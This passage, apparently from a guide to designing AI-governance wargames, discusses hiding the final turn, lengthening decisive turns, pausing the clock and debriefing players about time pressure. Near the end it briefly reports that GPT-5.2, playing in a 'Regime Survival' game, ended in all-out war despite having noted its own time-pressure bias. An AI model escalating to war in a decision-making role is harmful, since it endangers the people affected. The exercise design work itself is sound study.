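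The facilitator could secretly choose the last turn in advance instead of rolling dice. Players would get a schedule that runs into the spring of 2028, and the facilitator would stop the game somewhere before the schedule ends. Players would still know how long each turn was, but not which was the last. This works best if the session has an hour to spare, so that players can't guess the last turn from the time remaining.

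If the final turn has to be public, the facilitator can at least make its consequences last longer. Each team could write down how it would respond over the next year if another team broke the treaty, and the facilitator could spend ten minutes playing out those instructions. A team that cheated in December would then face sanctions in January. This gives players some reason to keep their word, though probably less than another turn would, because they would hear about the sanctions without having to deal with them.

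None of these methods helps if superintelligence itself makes retaliation impossible. In that case, the last turn is part of the scenario, and hiding it would make the exercise less realistic.

### Giving players more time to talk

A designer can reduce the hurry by shortening routine turns and lengthening decisive ones. Instead of six half-hour turns, a three-hour session could have four turns of 20 minutes and two of 50, with the long turns reserved for the treaty negotiations and the final decision about releasing the AI. The designer has to guess which turns will be decisive, and a group that reaches its crisis early will have only 20 minutes to deal with it.

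Longer turns also help show what caused a failure. If players with 50 minutes still break the treaty on the last turn, a lack of discussion probably wasn't the main reason.

The facilitator could also pause the scenario clock for ten minutes when two teams are close to an agreement, and treat their conversation as a single long meeting. Without the pause, ten minutes of negotiation in a three-month turn would give the AI another month of progress. The other teams could keep talking during the pause but not give new orders.

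Pauses need a limit, because a losing team will want more time to negotiate. Six teams with one ten-minute pause each could use up an hour of a four-hour session. Allowing only two pauses per session would limit the total to 20 minutes, and requiring both sides of a negotiation to agree to a pause would stop one team from using up both on its own.

Short deadlines are realistic for some decisions. A president may have only ten minutes to respond to a cyberattack, so an exercise about such decisions should keep the time limit short. But if the players are negotiating a treaty that would take diplomats several months, a ten-minute limit mostly tests how fast they can talk.

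### Asking about time in the debrief

The cheapest remedy is to ask players afterwards what they would have done with more time. The question should cover each pressure separately:

- What would you have done with another half-hour to talk?
- What would you have done if the AI's release had been three months later?
- What would you have done if you had known there would be another turn?

Players should write their answers before the discussion starts and before they learn what the other teams were hiding. They should also write down how much time they thought they had. Hermann points out that decision-makers act on their own interpretation of a situation. A team that wrongly believed the game was about to end may therefore have behaved as though it was.

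The answers are weak evidence. People are poor at predicting decisions in imagined situations, and a team that started a war has an obvious reason to blame time pressure. Knowing about the pressure may not protect players from it. In the Regime Survival game that ended in all-out war, GPT-5.2 had written six turns earlier that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations.

A facilitator with half an hour left could test the answers by replaying the final turn with one change, such as a promise that another turn will follow. The replay should come before the facilitator reveals any secrets. If the two governments now keep the treaty they broke the first time, they may well have broken it because they knew the turn was the last, although they have also just seen what happened when they broke it.
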